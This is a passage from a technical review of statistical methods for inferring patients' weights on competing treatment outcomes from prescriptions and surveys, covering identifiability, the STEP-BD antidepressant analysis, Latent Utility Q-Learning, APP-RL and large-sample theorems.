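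But every weight in the interval fits the data equally well. For example, weights of 0.41 and 0.69 lead to the same treatment for all 200 patients. Ten thousand more patients of the same two kinds would not narrow the interval, but a group with a threshold of 0.55 would, because weights of 0.5 and 0.6 would lead to different treatments for that group. Luckett and colleagues therefore assume that no two values of θ give the same rule, and their limit theorems require some patients close to the boundary between treatments.

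Every weight in the open interval leads to the same choices for future patients who resemble these ones, but which weight is correct matters if the clinic wants to use it to judge a new drug.

### When bad choices look like different aims

A weight that matches 90 of the doctors' 200 choices fits as well as one that matches 110, because 90 matches mean a 45% chance of choosing well, 110 mean a 55% chance, and both are equally far from a coin toss. The model favors a weight that makes the doctors' choices predictable, even if the weight usually disagrees with them.

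This becomes a problem as soon as the model is more flexible. If the doctors' success rate can differ between younger and older patients, the fitted rates are 80% and 70% with a weight between 0.4 and 0.7. They are 80% and 30% with a weight above 0.7, and 20% and 70% with a weight below 0.4. All three explanations fit the prescriptions equally well. The doctors could have made a mistake with the 30 older patients who got A, or those could be the only older patients they treated correctly.

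A doctor who errs systematically therefore looks like a doctor with the opposite aim. Luckett and colleagues show that this ambiguity can be ruled out if, for every kind of patient, doctors choose the best treatment more than half the time. If a rival set of weights recommended a different treatment for some patients, the doctors' success rate with those patients, judged by the rival weights, would be one minus the original rate. That is below one half, which violates the condition. In the example, only a weight between 0.4 and 0.7 meets the condition.

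They also give a more technical condition that allows worse doctors. Any rival weights must lead to the same choice as the true rule for some patients and a different choice for others, and patients' characteristics must vary enough within both groups. To fit the data, β would then have to equal its true value where the two rules agree and minus its true value where they disagree. Both can hold only if β is zero, meaning that the doctors choose as if by coin toss, which the condition excludes.

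When one treatment is better for a patient on both outcomes, it is the best choice at any weight, so these patients' prescriptions are direct evidence of how well doctors choose. This helps explain why, in the simulations with 100 patients and a true weight of 0.25, doctors who were right 20% of the time were as informative as doctors who were right 80% of the time. In both cases the estimates averaged 0.25, with a standard deviation of 0.05. When doctors were right 60% of the time, the estimates averaged 0.34 with a standard deviation of 0.24, so doctors who are only slightly better than chance provide very little information in a small sample. With 500 patients, the average at 60% was 0.25 and the standard deviation fell to 0.08.

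### Patients with identical records get identical weights

This model calculates each person's weight only from their recorded characteristics, so two people with the same record get the same weight even if their priorities differ. A survey can distinguish between them. The method therefore captures less individual variation than a survey does, and how much it captures depends on how well the record predicts priorities. In the Swedish arthritis survey, none of the disease-related variables predicted them.

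The loss can be serious when doctors are good at their job. In the earlier clinic, half of the patients have w = 0.8 and half have w = 0.2, and in this example nothing in their records distinguishes them. The doctors talk to their patients, learn what each one wants and always prescribe correctly, so half of the patients get A and half get B. An analyst who fits a single weight finds that any weight matches exactly half of the prescriptions, and concludes that the doctors choose no better than a coin toss. Any rule based on that weight gives everyone the same treatment, for an average utility of 6.0 or 5.5, compared with the 6.5 the doctors were achieving.

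A low estimated success rate can therefore mean either that doctors choose badly or that they know things about their patients that aren't in the records, and it's impossible to tell which from the prescriptions alone.

### Antidepressants in bipolar disorder

Luckett and colleagues applied the method to the decision whether to prescribe an antidepressant to people with bipolar disorder. Antidepressants may relieve their depression but can also set off mania. The data came from an American study, the Systematic Treatment Enhancement Program for Bipolar Disorder (STEP-BD). It enrolled 4,360 people from 1999 to 2005, according to *Understanding the STEP-BD Study*, an interview with Dr. Sachs of STEP-BD in the psychiatry newsletter The Carlat Report. Luckett and colleagues used the *standard care pathway*, in which psychiatrists chose the treatment, but don't state how many of its patients they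 analysed.

The outcomes were a depression score and a mania score, and lower was better on both. Patients counted as treated if they took any of ten antidepressants. The researchers used STEP-BD's separate randomised trial to select characteristics that predicted the outcomes: mood elevation, anxiety, irritability and the two starting scores. They added race, insurance, age and substance abuse, which predicted who got an antidepressant in ordinary care. In a second analysis, they replaced the mania score with the average severity of side effects.

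They fitted three versions of the model to each pair of outcomes. Where the weight varies between patients, the table gives the average:

| Weight | Chance of best treatment | Depression weight (against mania) | Gain | Depression weight (against side effects) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same for all | Same for all | 0.039 | 1.8% | 0.601 | 5.2% |
| Same for all | Varies | 0.039 | 3.9% | 0.100 | 5.7% |
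| Varies | Varies | 0.334 | 8.3% | 0.378 | 6.1% |

The gain is the estimated improvement in utility over the care patients actually received. The researchers calculated it by repeatedly fitting the rule on four-fifths of the patients and evaluating it on the rest.

The average estimated chance that a patient got the best treatment was between 0.431 and 0.448 in the mania analysis, and between 0.462 and 0.487 in the side-effects analysis. All of these are below one half, so the fitted models violate the coin-toss condition for at least some patients. Identification must then depend on the technical condition, which is much harder to judge.

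In the version with a single weight and a single success rate, the estimated success rate is the share of prescriptions that match the rule, and an unrestricted search picks the weight for which that share is furthest from 50% in either direction. It would have picked a depression weight of 0.039 because psychiatrists went against that weight's rule 57% of the time. A search limited to weights whose rule psychiatrists followed more than half the time would have picked a different one. We therefore shouldn't conclude that psychiatrists, or their patients, cared roughly 25 times as much about a point of mania as about a point of depression.

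The weights are also unstable. In the side-effects analysis, the weight on depression fell from 0.601 to 0.100 when the only change was to let the psychiatrists' success rate vary. In an earlier version of the paper, Luckett and colleagues used only age and substance abuse as characteristics in the mania analysis. When the depression weight was the same for everyone, it was 0.115 in that version and 0.039 in the published one. When it varied between people, it averaged 0.173 in the earlier version and 0.334 in the published one.

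One likely reason is that these patients faced little trade-off. Among people without a history of substance abuse, those who took antidepressants had less depression and about the same level of mania. Among people with such a history, those who took them seemed worse on both. If the drugs caused these differences, the best treatment for most people hardly depends on how they weigh depression against mania, so their prescriptions contain little information about those weights.

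The estimated gains are more believable than the weights, because all three rules in the mania analysis improved both average scores, which is a gain however we weigh the two outcomes. The rule with varying weights lowered the depression score from 2.480 to 2.321 and the mania score from 0.868 to 0.804. But Luckett and colleagues don't compare these rules with one that uses equal weights or a single outcome, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from estimating weights and how much from predicting the drugs' effects. The percentages also aren't fully comparable, since each uses the utility its own model estimated.

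### What else a prescription reflects

Treatments assigned at random carry no information about weights. If a coin toss had decided the 200 prescriptions, we would expect about 100 matches at any weight. For this reason, Luckett and colleagues say their method can't use STEP-BD's randomised patients to infer preferences. Those patients are still valuable for estimating the drugs' effects, the first step of the procedure. *The Two-Outcome Problem*, a blog post about the project, describes this approach as unusual. Statisticians normally try to adjust data from ordinary care to resemble a randomised trial, but this method relies on the lack of randomisation to infer preferences.

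Zitovsky and colleagues object that in many healthcare datasets the decisions are random, or are made by patients themselves or by clinicians who choose badly. Decisions by patients seem the least worrying, since patients presumably know their own priorities better than a doctor does, though they may know less about the drugs. Occasional bad choices are also manageable because the model allows for them. Cases are harder when something other than the patient's priorities pushes many decisions the same way.

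**Mistaken beliefs.** Suppose all the younger patients in the example have w = 0.5, so A is best for them, but their doctors believe that A lowers clarity by 4.5 points, when it really lowers it by 2. Under that belief, the threshold is 4.5 / (3 + 4.5) = 0.6, and the doctors mostly prescribe B. An analyst who knows the drug's true effects will mistake the doctors' factual error for a lower weight and conclude that w is below 0.4. This is a realistic problem in bipolar disorder. *Questions and Answers for the Systematic Treatment Enhancement Program for Bipolar Disorder*, a background page from the US National Institute of Mental Health, gives doctors' uncertainty about which treatments work best as a reason for the study. One remedy is to calculate the thresholds from what doctors believed at the time, either by asking them or by estimating their beliefs from the evidence then available.

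**Habit and training.** If the doctors had given A to 80 patients in each age group out of habit, a weight above 0.7 would match 160 of the 200 prescriptions, and the habit would look like a strong desire for pain relief. The Carlat Report's *The STEP-BD Study* describes how psychiatrists in STEP-BD had 20 hours of training and a "menu of reasonable choices" written by a committee of experts. They followed the guidelines for about 80% of patients, so weights estimated from their choices may partly reflect the committee's weights.

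Insurance had the largest coefficient, 4.26, in the model of how patients weigh depression against mania. If the researchers coded insurance as 0 or 1, a patient with a depression weight of 0.10 without insurance would have a weight of 0.89 with it. Insurance probably doesn't change people's priorities that much. Insured patients may have found antidepressants easier to afford. The estimate is also very imprecise, with a standard error of 3.24, so insurance may have had no effect.

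Luckett and colleagues tested whether weights varied between patients and got a p-value below 0.001 in both analyses. When they simulated patients who all had the same weight, the test wrongly found variation less than 1% of the time, so it seems cautious when the model is right. But the test can't distinguish a difference in priorities from a difference in cost, because either would change who gets the drug. The method extends to three outcomes, so if the records include what each patient paid, the analyst can add cost as a third outcome with its own weight. In simulations with three outcomes, the method still came close to the best possible value in large samples.

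Another improvement is to make mistakes depend on what is at stake. In Luckett and colleagues' model, a doctor is no less likely to make a large error than a trivial one, unless the patient's recorded characteristics happen to predict the difference. The models for survey choices suggest an alternative:

P(doctor prescribes A) = σ(c + s × (utility of A − utility of B))

The slope s describes how consistently doctors respond to differences in utility, and c represents a general habit of prescribing A. The difference in utility is 5w − 2 for the younger patients and 5w − 3.5 for the older ones. If we assume no habit (c = 0), prescribing rates of 80% and 30% imply s = 1.49 and w = 0.59. The same 200 prescriptions previously narrowed w only to between 0.4 and 0.7, and the extra precision comes entirely from assuming this curve and no habit. If we let c vary, many combinations of c and w fit equally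 well.

### Combining survey answers with prescriptions

A survey can provide a separate estimate of w. Suppose the clinic asks some of its patients to make paired choices, and their average weight is 0.5. Putting w = 0.5 into the formula gives c = 0.64, which means the doctors lean towards A and would prescribe it 65% of the time to patients for whom A and B are equally good. Without the survey, the analyst would have mistaken part of that habit for a stronger preference for relief.

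Prescriptions involve real drugs with measurable effects, so thresholds such as 0.4 and 0.7 can also fix the scale that the survey's yes-or-no questions don't determine. Even a small survey can show whether doctors' choices tend to agree with what patients say they want, which is a partial check on the coin-toss condition.

Bayes' rule can also update the estimate for an individual patient after each prescription. The patient who answered yes, yes, no in the earlier example had an expected weight of 0.60 on relief, with probabilities of 0.11, 0.44 and 0.45 for weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Suppose A is the better choice when the weight is above 0.4, B is better below that, and the doctor makes the better choice 75% of the time. The doctor would then prescribe B with probability 0.75 if the weight is 0.2, and 0.25 if it is 0.5 or 0.8. If the doctor prescribes B, the probabilities of the three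 weights become about 0.27, 0.36 and 0.37, and the expected weight falls to 0.53. If the doctor prescribes A, it rises to 0.63. One prescription changes the estimate only a little, but a patient with a long-term illness may have dozens.

This calculation is valid only if the doctor's decision provides evidence beyond the survey. If the doctor read the answers and followed them, the analyst would be counting the same evidence twice. The survey-based methods assume, as Kosorok and colleagues state for Butler's method, that the treatment decision adds no information beyond the record and the answers. That assumption is safe in a randomised trial, but it fails in ordinary care if doctors learn things about patients' priorities in conversation that no questionnaire recorded. A combined model would try to use that information.

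The two kinds of data can also disagree. If the survey implies an average weight of 0.6 and the prescriptions imply 0.3, a pooled estimate of 0.45 may describe neither what patients want nor what doctors do. The analyst should first fit each source separately, then check whether a habit, a cost or a mistaken belief could explain the gap. If nothing does, a clinic that wants to follow its patients' priorities should normally rely on the survey, because the patients answered it themselves. This assumes that the questions described real trade-offs and the answers were consistent.

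## Turning estimated weights into decisions

A clinic that has estimated a patient's weights still has to combine them with predictions of what each treatment would do. The patient who answered yes, yes, no has an expected weight of about 0.60 on relief. Treatment A is expected to give relief of 8 and clarity of 4, and B to give 5 and 6, so the natural calculation is:

A: 0.60 × 8 + 0.40 × 4 = 6.4

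B: 0.60 × 5 + 0.40 × 6 = 5.4

This calculation implies that the patient should take A, but it multiplies an average weight by average outcomes, which gives the right answer only if weights and outcomes are unrelated among patients with the same records.

### When we can multiply the averages

Let w be a patient's weight on relief, and let R and C be the relief and clarity that the patient would have on a particular treatment. The clinic knows none of these exactly. Given the patient's record, the expected utility of the treatment is

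E[wR + (1 − w)C] = E[w] × E[R] + (1 − E[w]) × E[C] + Cov(w, R − C)

The first two terms are the calculation above. The last is a covariance, which is positive if, among patients with the same record, those who care more about relief also get more relief compared with clarity. It is zero if weights are independent of outcomes given the record.

The same holds for any number of outcomes. Write e for the list of weights, Y for the outcome vector, H for the recorded history and a for the last treatment. Under independence,

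E[e · Y | H, a] = E[e | H] · E[Y | H, a]

where the dot means multiplying each weight by its outcome and adding up the results. This factorisation lets an analyst estimate the weights from the survey and the treatment effects from the outcomes, with a different method for each.

The covariance can change the decision. Suppose half of the patients have w = 0.8, half have w = 0.2, and their records are identical. Those with w = 0.8 care about relief because their pain is stubborn, and A gives them relief of only 6. It gives the others 10, so the average is still 8. Multiplying average weights by average outcomes gives A a utility of 6.0 and B 5.5. But A is worth 5.6 to the first group and 5.2 to the second, an average of 5.4, so B is better. If the record showed how stubborn each patient's pain was, the clinic could predict relief separately for the two groups and the error would disappear.

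### Sequential preference independence

Zitovsky and colleagues need this independence at every decision, and call it *sequential preference independence*. In symbols, for each stage k,

e ⊥ (A_k, Y) | H_k

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", A_k is the treatment at stage k, and H_k is everything recorded before that treatment, including survey answers. In words, once we know a patient's history, learning their true weights would not help us predict which treatment they get or how well they do.

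Randomisation guarantees only the part of the assumption about treatment. Relief and clarity can still depend on what a patient values, as in the stubborn-pain example. Kosorok and colleagues describe a weaker version of the assumption that keeps only the part about treatment. The analyst must then model the product of weight and outcome directly, which requires assuming how relief varies with the unobserved w.

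They also state that the full condition holds whenever Butler's lemma applies. This offers limited reassurance, because the lemma guarantees only that some substitute weight has the right properties, whereas a survey estimates the patients' actual weights. In the stubborn-pain example, any substitute weight below 0.4 leads to B, the better treatment, but the patients' actual weights average 0.5 and lead to A.

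### Do people do better on the treatment they want?

The assumption could fail if patients respond better to treatments they like. *Patients’ preferences within randomised trials* (2008) combined individual records from eight trials of treatments for back, neck and shoulder pain, with 1,594 participants. Each trial asked participants which treatment they wanted before randomising them.

Participants who got the treatment they wanted did better than those with no preference, by 0.162 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.011 to 0.314). They also did better than participants who got the treatment they did not want, by 0.152 (−0.035 to 0.339), but this interval includes zero, so chance could explain the difference. Participants who got the unwanted treatment did not do visibly worse than those with no preference, and they were less likely to drop out before the first follow-up.

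These were preferences for treatments, not weights on outcomes. Someone may prefer exercise to a drug because a friend recommended it. Participants also reported their own outcomes and knew which treatment they were getting, so some may have rated their pain lower because they were pleased with it.

An effect of this size would change the recommendation only for patients who are already close to the threshold. Suppose everyone with w = 0.8 wants A, everyone with w = 0.2 wants B, and a standard deviation is 2 points, so that getting the wanted treatment adds about 0.3 points. A's average advantage over B then rises from 0.50 to 0.59 if the whole gain is in relief, and falls to 0.41 if it is all in clarity. If both outcomes improve equally, R − C and the advantage stay the same. Even at the top of the confidence interval, the advantage would shift by only about 0.2 points.

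Effects could be larger elsewhere. Kido (2023), in *Incorporating Preferences Into Treatment Assignment Problems*, cites studies in education, medical care and energy saving where the effect of a treatment depended on whether people wanted it. Kido mainly examines what happens when a policymaker uses such differences to assign treatments. Suppose treatment 1 lowers the outcome by 1 for people who want it and raises it by 1 for people who want treatment 0. The rule with the best average outcome gives everyone the treatment they don't want. But if people know the rule, they will lie to get the treatment they want, which gives them the worse outcome. If the two groups are the same size, the policymaker can do no better than ignore what people say.

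Kido also criticises the design used in the eight pain trials. If a coin toss decides the treatment, participants gain nothing by answering truthfully, so some of the recorded preferences may be false. Careless answers would make the measured effect too small. Kido suggests two alternatives. Researchers can give people a slightly higher chance of getting the treatment they ask for, which gives them a reason to answer truthfully, or they can randomise people to treatment 1, treatment 0 or a free choice between the two.

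Researchers can use the free-choice group to estimate how people do on a treatment they would not have chosen, which cannot be observed directly. Suppose 60% of the free-choice group choose treatment 1 and have an average outcome of 8, while the people assigned to treatment 1 average 7.4. About 60% of the assigned group would also have chosen it and should average 8. The other 40% must then average (7.4 − 0.6 × 8) / 0.4 = 6.5. This assumes that being free to choose does not affect the outcome. If a trial also surveyed outcome weights, researchers could check whether the people who do better on a treatment are the ones whose weights favour it.

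### Can a better survey solve the problem?

Zitovsky and colleagues reply that a detailed enough survey can account for the dependence, because weights and outcomes need to be independent only among people with the same history, which includes their survey answers. The survey can measure w so precisely that people with the same answers have nearly the same weight, leaving almost no variation in weight to covary with the outcomes. Or it can record whatever links weights to outcomes, such as how hard the pain is to relieve or which treatment the patient wants.

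The second way is more realistic. Three answers reduced the standard deviation of our patient's weight only from 0.24 to 0.20, but one question about how well earlier painkillers worked might remove most of the problem in the stubborn-pain example. The 2008 trials show that it is easy to ask people which treatment they want.

The regression that predicts outcomes must also use the questionnaire answers. Butler and colleagues include the items in both of their outcome regressions and let the effect of treatment vary with each item. An analyst who leaves the items out to reduce the number of parameters will predict the same relief for patients whose answers show that they respond differently to treatment.

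No dataset can confirm the assumption, because w is never observed. One warning sign is a treatment effect that varies strongly with the survey answers, even after the analyst accounts for the medical record. If the preferences that the survey measures are related to outcomes, the preferences it misses may be related to them too.

The reply also assumes that patients answer honestly. Honest answers usually serve patients best when the clinic uses them to give patients what they value. But suppose a patient with w = 0.45 would do better on A, and the prior pulls the clinic's estimate down to 0.38. The clinic will prescribe B, and the patient could gain 0.25 points by exaggerating how much relief matters. Patients who want a particular drug for other reasons have a stronger motive to exaggerate.

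### Latent Utility Q-Learning step by step

In Zitovsky and colleagues' method, the outcome vector is measured after the last treatment, and earlier results are part of the history. The algorithm works backwards:

1. Fit the survey model to everyone's answers. Then compute each patient's average weights from the history available just before the last treatment.
2. Regress the final outcomes on that history and the last treatment. Use the regressions to predict each patient's outcomes under every treatment available to them.
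3. Multiply the average weights by the predicted outcomes and add the results. The treatment with the highest total is the recommendation for the last stage, and the total is the patient's value at that stage.
4. Go back one stage. Regress the value from step 3 on the earlier history and treatment. The treatment with the highest prediction is the recommendation for this stage, and the prediction is the patient's new value.
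5. Repeat step 4 until the first stage.

Only step 3 multiplies weights by outcomes. This gives each patient a single number, and the remaining steps are ordinary Q-learning. At the earlier stages, the survey answers are used to predict the value a patient will eventually reach.

To use the policy, a clinic surveys a new patient before the first treatment, applies the first rule, then updates the history and applies the next rule.

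### Why earlier stages can't multiply averages

Using step 3 at every stage gives the wrong answer if the clinic will learn more about the patient's weights later, although it would be simpler. At stage 1, it would mean multiplying the patient's average weights by the average final outcomes after each first treatment.

Suppose a patient is equally likely to care only about the first outcome or only about the second. The clinic will learn which from a survey before the last treatment, and can then choose a treatment that gives 1 on the outcome the patient values and 0 on the other. Utility will be 1 either way, so the expected utility is 1. But the average weights are 0.5 and 0.5, and so are the average outcomes, so multiplying the averages gives 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5.

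The product is too low because the policy gives people more of what they value, which links weights to outcomes. This happens even if sequential preference independence holds in the trial data. In a SMART, the last treatment can be assigned at random, so the later survey has no influence on it, but the estimated policy uses that survey to choose the treatment.

The error can also change which treatment is chosen first. In an earlier example, one starting drug left both A and B available, while another led to a fixed result of 7 for relief and 5.5 for clarity. Suppose the patient is equally likely to have w = 0.8 or w = 0.2, and a later survey will show which weight is correct.

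| Calculation | Flexible drug | Fixed drug | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the values after the later survey | (7.2 + 5.8) / 2 = 6.5 | 6.25 | Flexible |
| Multiply average weights by average outcomes | 0.5 × 6.5 + 0.5 × 5 = 5.75 | 6.25 | Fixed |
| Choose between A and B now, at w = 0.5 | 6.0 | 6.25 | Fixed |

Only the first calculation is correct. The second values the flexible drug as if the later choice between A and B were made by coin toss, and the third leaves out the later survey. Both of these therefore undervalue a first treatment that leaves later choices available.

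Regressing the next stage's value also accounts for what patients' satisfaction with a first treatment shows about their weights. If two first treatments are otherwise equally good, the one whose results show more about a patient's weights can lead to a better choice of second treatment.

Zitovsky and colleagues state that the product formula holds at every stage. That is wrong for the value of following the best policy whenever later information about weights will affect treatment. In their proofs, they correctly use the product only at the last stage and regress the next stage's value at earlier stages. The product is also valid at earlier stages if the patient's weights are already known exactly or the later treatments are fixed in advance.

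The formulas for earlier stages in Zhong and Wang and in *Survival Augmented Patient Preference Incorporated Reinforcement Learning to Evaluate Tailoring Variables* have the same problem. They multiply a patient's later weight by outcomes predicted from the earlier history, which again gives 0.5 in the two-person example. The algorithms in both papers avoid this mistake by calculating each patient's later utility before averaging, so new software should follow the algorithms rather than the formulas.

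Accounts differ on whether the multistage method in Butler's dissertation considers outcomes beyond the next one. Zitovsky and colleagues wrote in an earlier version of their paper that it considers only the next outcome. But Butler's abstract describes Q-learning that assumes the best treatment at later stages, which would take later outcomes into account.

### One decision between two treatments

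With a single decision, the algorithm stops after step 3. Butler and colleagues' rule is to choose the treatment a with the highest value of

m × Q_Y(x, s, a) + (1 − m) × Q_Z(x, s, a)

Here m is the patient's average weight on the first outcome, x is the medical record and s is the list of survey answers. Q_Y and Q_Z are the outcomes predicted by two linear regressions.

In CATIE, the schizophrenia trial, the main effect of treatment had opposite signs in the two regressions, and both effects varied with patients' characteristics. Individual weights are most useful in this situation. But participants had received one of five drugs, and the analysis combined the four newer ones into a single treatment, so a doctor cannot use the resulting rule to choose among them. The arithmetic in step 3 works equally well with all five drugs kept separate.

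### Length of life against quality of life

Many studies of serious illness end while some participants are still alive, and researchers sometimes lose touch with others earlier. Their survival times are *censored*, meaning researchers know only that these participants lived at least until a certain date. Zhong, Wang and Wang adapt Q-learning to censored data, using chronic kidney disease as an example.

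Let S be the time a patient survives and q their average quality of life, from 0 to 1. The utility is

qS + (1 − Φ(h)) × (S − qS)

If Φ(h) is 0, only survival time counts. If it is 1, the utility is quality-adjusted time, so a day at quality 0.5 counts as half a day. Suppose one treatment gives 300 days at quality 0.5 and another gives 200 days at quality 0.9. Their utilities are 300 − 150Φ(h) and 200 − 20Φ(h), so the second treatment is better when Φ(h) is above 0.77.

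The method covers two stages. The first lasts a fixed time and everyone survives it, while deaths and censoring happen in the second. The stage 2 regression uses only patients whose survival time is known. Because long survivors are more likely to be censored, it gives more weight to patients who were unlikely to be observed until death. If half of the patients with a certain record have a known survival time, each of those counts twice. This works only if censoring is unrelated to survival among patients with the same record and treatment.

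At stage 1, the analyst adds each patient's first-stage utility to their highest predicted utility at stage 2. Censored patients can contribute again here because the calculation needs only a predicted utility for stage 2.

The derivation also assumes that quality and length of life are independent, given the patient's record and survey answers. This is doubtful, because sicker people often live both shorter and worse lives. Suppose half of the patients live 100 days at quality 0.2 and half live 300 days at quality 0.8. Quality-adjusted time averages 130 days, but multiplying average length by average quality gives 200 × 0.5 = 100 days. It is safer to calculate each patient's quality-adjusted time first and regress that.

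Zhong, Wang and Wang also calculate confidence intervals for *tailoring variables*, the characteristics that affect which treatment is best. If a variable shows no sign of mattering, a clinic may not need to collect it. The usual bootstrap, which repeats the analysis on random samples of the patients, can fail at stage 1 because taking the maximum at stage 2 creates a kink. They use smaller samples, of size

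m = n^((1 + ξ(1 − p)) / (1 + ξ))

where n is the number of patients, p is the estimated share for whom the second treatment makes little difference, and ξ controls how much smaller the samples are. With 500 patients, p = 0.75 and ξ = 0.01, m is about 477. The right ξ is hard to guess, so they recommend choosing m with a second layer of bootstrap samples.

Bakoyannis's method for several states of health is an alternative. It uses information from censored patients without modelling how the outcome depends on treatment and patient characteristics, but covers only a short list of weights.

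### Decision trees that correct their own predictions

Zhong and Wang's APP-RL first calculates each patient's utility U from their estimated weight and observed outcomes. It then estimates how well a treatment would do if everyone took it. For each patient, let μ be the predicted utility under that treatment and π the estimated probability of receiving it. A patient who received it contributes

μ + (U − μ) / π

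and a patient who did not contributes only μ. The estimate is the average contribution.

Suppose half of the patients received A, and the model predicts a utility of 6 when the true average is 7. Those who received A contribute 6 + (7 − 6) / 0.5 = 8 on average, and the others contribute 6. The overall average is 7, so the correction removes the error. If the predictions are right and the probabilities are wrong, U − μ averages zero, so the wrong probabilities don't bias the estimate. Statisticians call this estimator *doubly robust* because only one of the two models has to be correct.

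Neither model protects against errors in the weights. If a patient with w = 0.2 takes A, the true utility is 4.8. An analyst who estimates w as 0.5 will record 6.0, and the formula will use that number as if it had been observed. The method still assumes no unmeasured confounding.

An algorithm then uses the estimates to build a decision tree. It starts with all patients in one group and finds the best single treatment for that group. It then tries splitting the group in two by a characteristic such as age, with a separate treatment for each side, and keeps the split with the highest estimated average utility. It repeats this within each new group until the gain is too small, the groups would have too few patients, or the tree reaches a maximum depth.

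In the earlier clinic with 100 younger and 100 older patients, A is better above a weight of 0.4 for the younger group and 0.7 for the older one. If half of each group has w = 0.8 and half has w = 0.2, the best single treatment is B. Giving A to the younger patients and B to the older ones raises average utility by 0.25 compared with giving everyone B. If the tree could also split by accurately estimated weight, the gain over giving everyone B would be 0.625.

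But Zhong and Wang's trees split on patient characteristics, which do not include the current survey answers, so two patients with the same characteristics get the same treatment even if they weigh the outcomes differently. The weights influence only which treatment is best for the group on average. To personalise treatment by preference, an analyst should let the tree split on the estimated weight as well. A doctor could still read the resulting rules, such as "if the patient is younger and their weight on relief is above 0.4, give A."

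For earlier stages, APP-RL keeps each patient's observed utilities and adds the estimated utility lost when later treatments were not the best. Suppose a patient had a utility of 4 at stage 1 and 5 at stage 2, and the model predicts 5.5 for the stage 2 treatment they received and 6.5 for the best one. The total carried back to stage 1 is 4 + 5 + (6.5 − 5.5) = 10. Ordinary Q-learning would carry back 4 + 6.5 = 10.5. When a patient got the best stage 2 treatment, the adjustment is zero and errors in the model don't affect the total. This helps stop errors from building up over many stages.

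APP-RL also lets weights change between stages, which creates a problem if the first treatment causes the change. Suppose a patient would have relief of 8 and clarity of 4 at stage 2 whether they started on drug A or drug B. After drug A, w is still 0.5 and their utility is 6.0. After drug B, they have grown used to a foggy head, so w is 0.8 and their utility is 7.2. The algorithm ranks drug B higher, though it improves neither outcome. A clinic can check for this by recalculating each policy's value with the weights patients had at the start.

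### Choosing among the methods

| Situation | Method |
|---|---|
| One decision, two treatments and two outcomes | Butler's rule |
| Three or more outcomes, or several stages with stable weights | Latent Utility Q-Learning |
| Length against quality of life over two stages, with incomplete follow-up | The survival version |
| Two outcomes and changing priorities, where clinicians want a readable rule | APP-RL, with the estimated weight as a possible split |

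APP-RL is also worth considering when the data come from ordinary care, because the analyst may understand how doctors chose treatments better than how outcomes arise, or the reverse. In a randomised trial the treatment probabilities are known, so the correction works even if the outcome model is poor. Latent Utility Q-Learning suits a large survey with many kinds of questions, provided the trial has enough participants to estimate the parameters.

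A study may need parts of more than one method. For example, for three outcomes with censored survival, an analyst could combine Latent Utility Q-Learning's weights with the survival version's adjustment for censoring. The analyst would need to test the combination first.

None of these methods handles disagreement between people who share a decision. *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)* points out that the Butler, survival and Latent Utility methods follow the patient's preferences and do not model conflicts between patients and providers. If a patient's weights favor option A and the doctor's favor option B, it is better to show both recommendations than to average their weights, because averaging would hide a disagreement they could discuss.

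## What has been proved about the estimators

Statisticians have proved several results about how these estimators behave in large samples. An estimator is *consistent* if its error approaches zero as the number of participants grows, but analysts can't determine from consistency alone how many participants are enough. The *rate* is how quickly the error shrinks. The *limit distribution* describes how the remaining error varies from sample to sample, and analysts need it to calculate confidence intervals.

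Some theorems concern the weights or the parameters of a survey model, and others concern the value of the estimated policy. A policy can have nearly the best possible value even when some weights are quite wrong, because many errors don't move a weight across the threshold where the policy would choose a different treatment.

### Butler's two theorems

Kosorok and colleagues present two theorems from Butler and colleagues' 2018 paper. Both apply to a single decision between two treatments. If the trial grows but the survey keeps the same number of questions, the value of the estimated rule approaches that of the best rule based on patients' records and answers. If the number of questions also grows without limit, the value approaches that of an *oracle*, a rule that uses every patient's actual preference.

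In the pain example, half of the patients have w = 0.8 and half have w = 0.2. Suppose the clinic asks three questions like the one about a foggy head, and 90% of the first group and 30% of the second say yes to each. The best rule gives A to patients who say yes at least twice, which yields an average utility of 6.36. An oracle would achieve 6.5. With only these three questions, even a trial of a million people couldn't get the clinic above 6.36.

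Both theorems rest on three assumptions:

- The survey has at least three questions, and their number grows more slowly than eⁿ, where n is the number of participants.
- For every set of answers, the estimated trait approaches the value that the same formula would give with the true intercepts and slopes.
- The predicted outcomes approach the true expected outcomes for every kind of patient and both treatments.

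The upper limit on the number of questions hardly matters, since e²⁰ is already about 485 million. The minimum is probably three because two questions give too few proportions to estimate the model's parameters. Two yes-or-no questions have four possible pairs of answers, which give three independent proportions, but the model has four parameters (two intercepts and two slopes). Three questions give seven independent proportions for six parameters.

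The most important assumption is the one about the trait. Butler and colleagues assume that their latent model is consistent and do not derive its limit distribution, as Zitovsky and colleagues point out. The theorems therefore show that good estimates of preferences and outcomes lead to a good rule, but not that the survey will produce good estimates of preferences.

The fixed-survey theorem, as Kosorok and colleagues state it, also has a problem because it uses Butler's quick estimate of the trait. Take three questions with intercepts of 0 and slopes of 1, and a patient who answers yes, yes, no. The quick method solves 3σ(h) = 2, which gives h = 0.69 and a weight of 0.76. But if traits follow a standard normal distribution, patients with these answers have an average weight of only 0.59. For the older pain patients in an earlier example, whose threshold was 0.7, the quick estimate leads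 to A when B is better on average. More participants wouldn't help, because this calculation already uses the true intercepts and slopes. An analyst can avoid the problem by using the average weight under the full posterior. Adding informative questions to the survey also shrinks the discrepancy.

### Weights estimated from prescriptions

Luckett and colleagues prove that their estimates of the weight function and of doctors' reliability are consistent, and that the value of the estimated policy approaches the best possible value. They assume that both logistic formulas are correct, that the outcome predictions are consistent, and that the weights can be identified from the prescriptions, which holds under the conditions given earlier.

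The benchmark is the best policy based on patients' records, but that policy still gives the same treatment to people with the same record, even if their priorities differ. The theorem also gives no convergence rate for the policy's value, so it doesn't provide a confidence interval for how much the policy improves on ordinary care.

Luckett and colleagues prove that the error in the estimated weights shrinks at a *root-n* rate. The typical error is proportional to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many patients. The error generally does not follow a normal distribution.

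In most statistical models, the likelihood changes smoothly with the parameters and looks like a parabola near its peak. The position of the peak then depends on a sum of small contributions, one from each participant, which is approximately normal in large samples. With prescriptions, the recommended treatment switches from one drug to the other when the weight crosses a patient's threshold. The average likelihood over many patients therefore has a sharp peak, like a tent.

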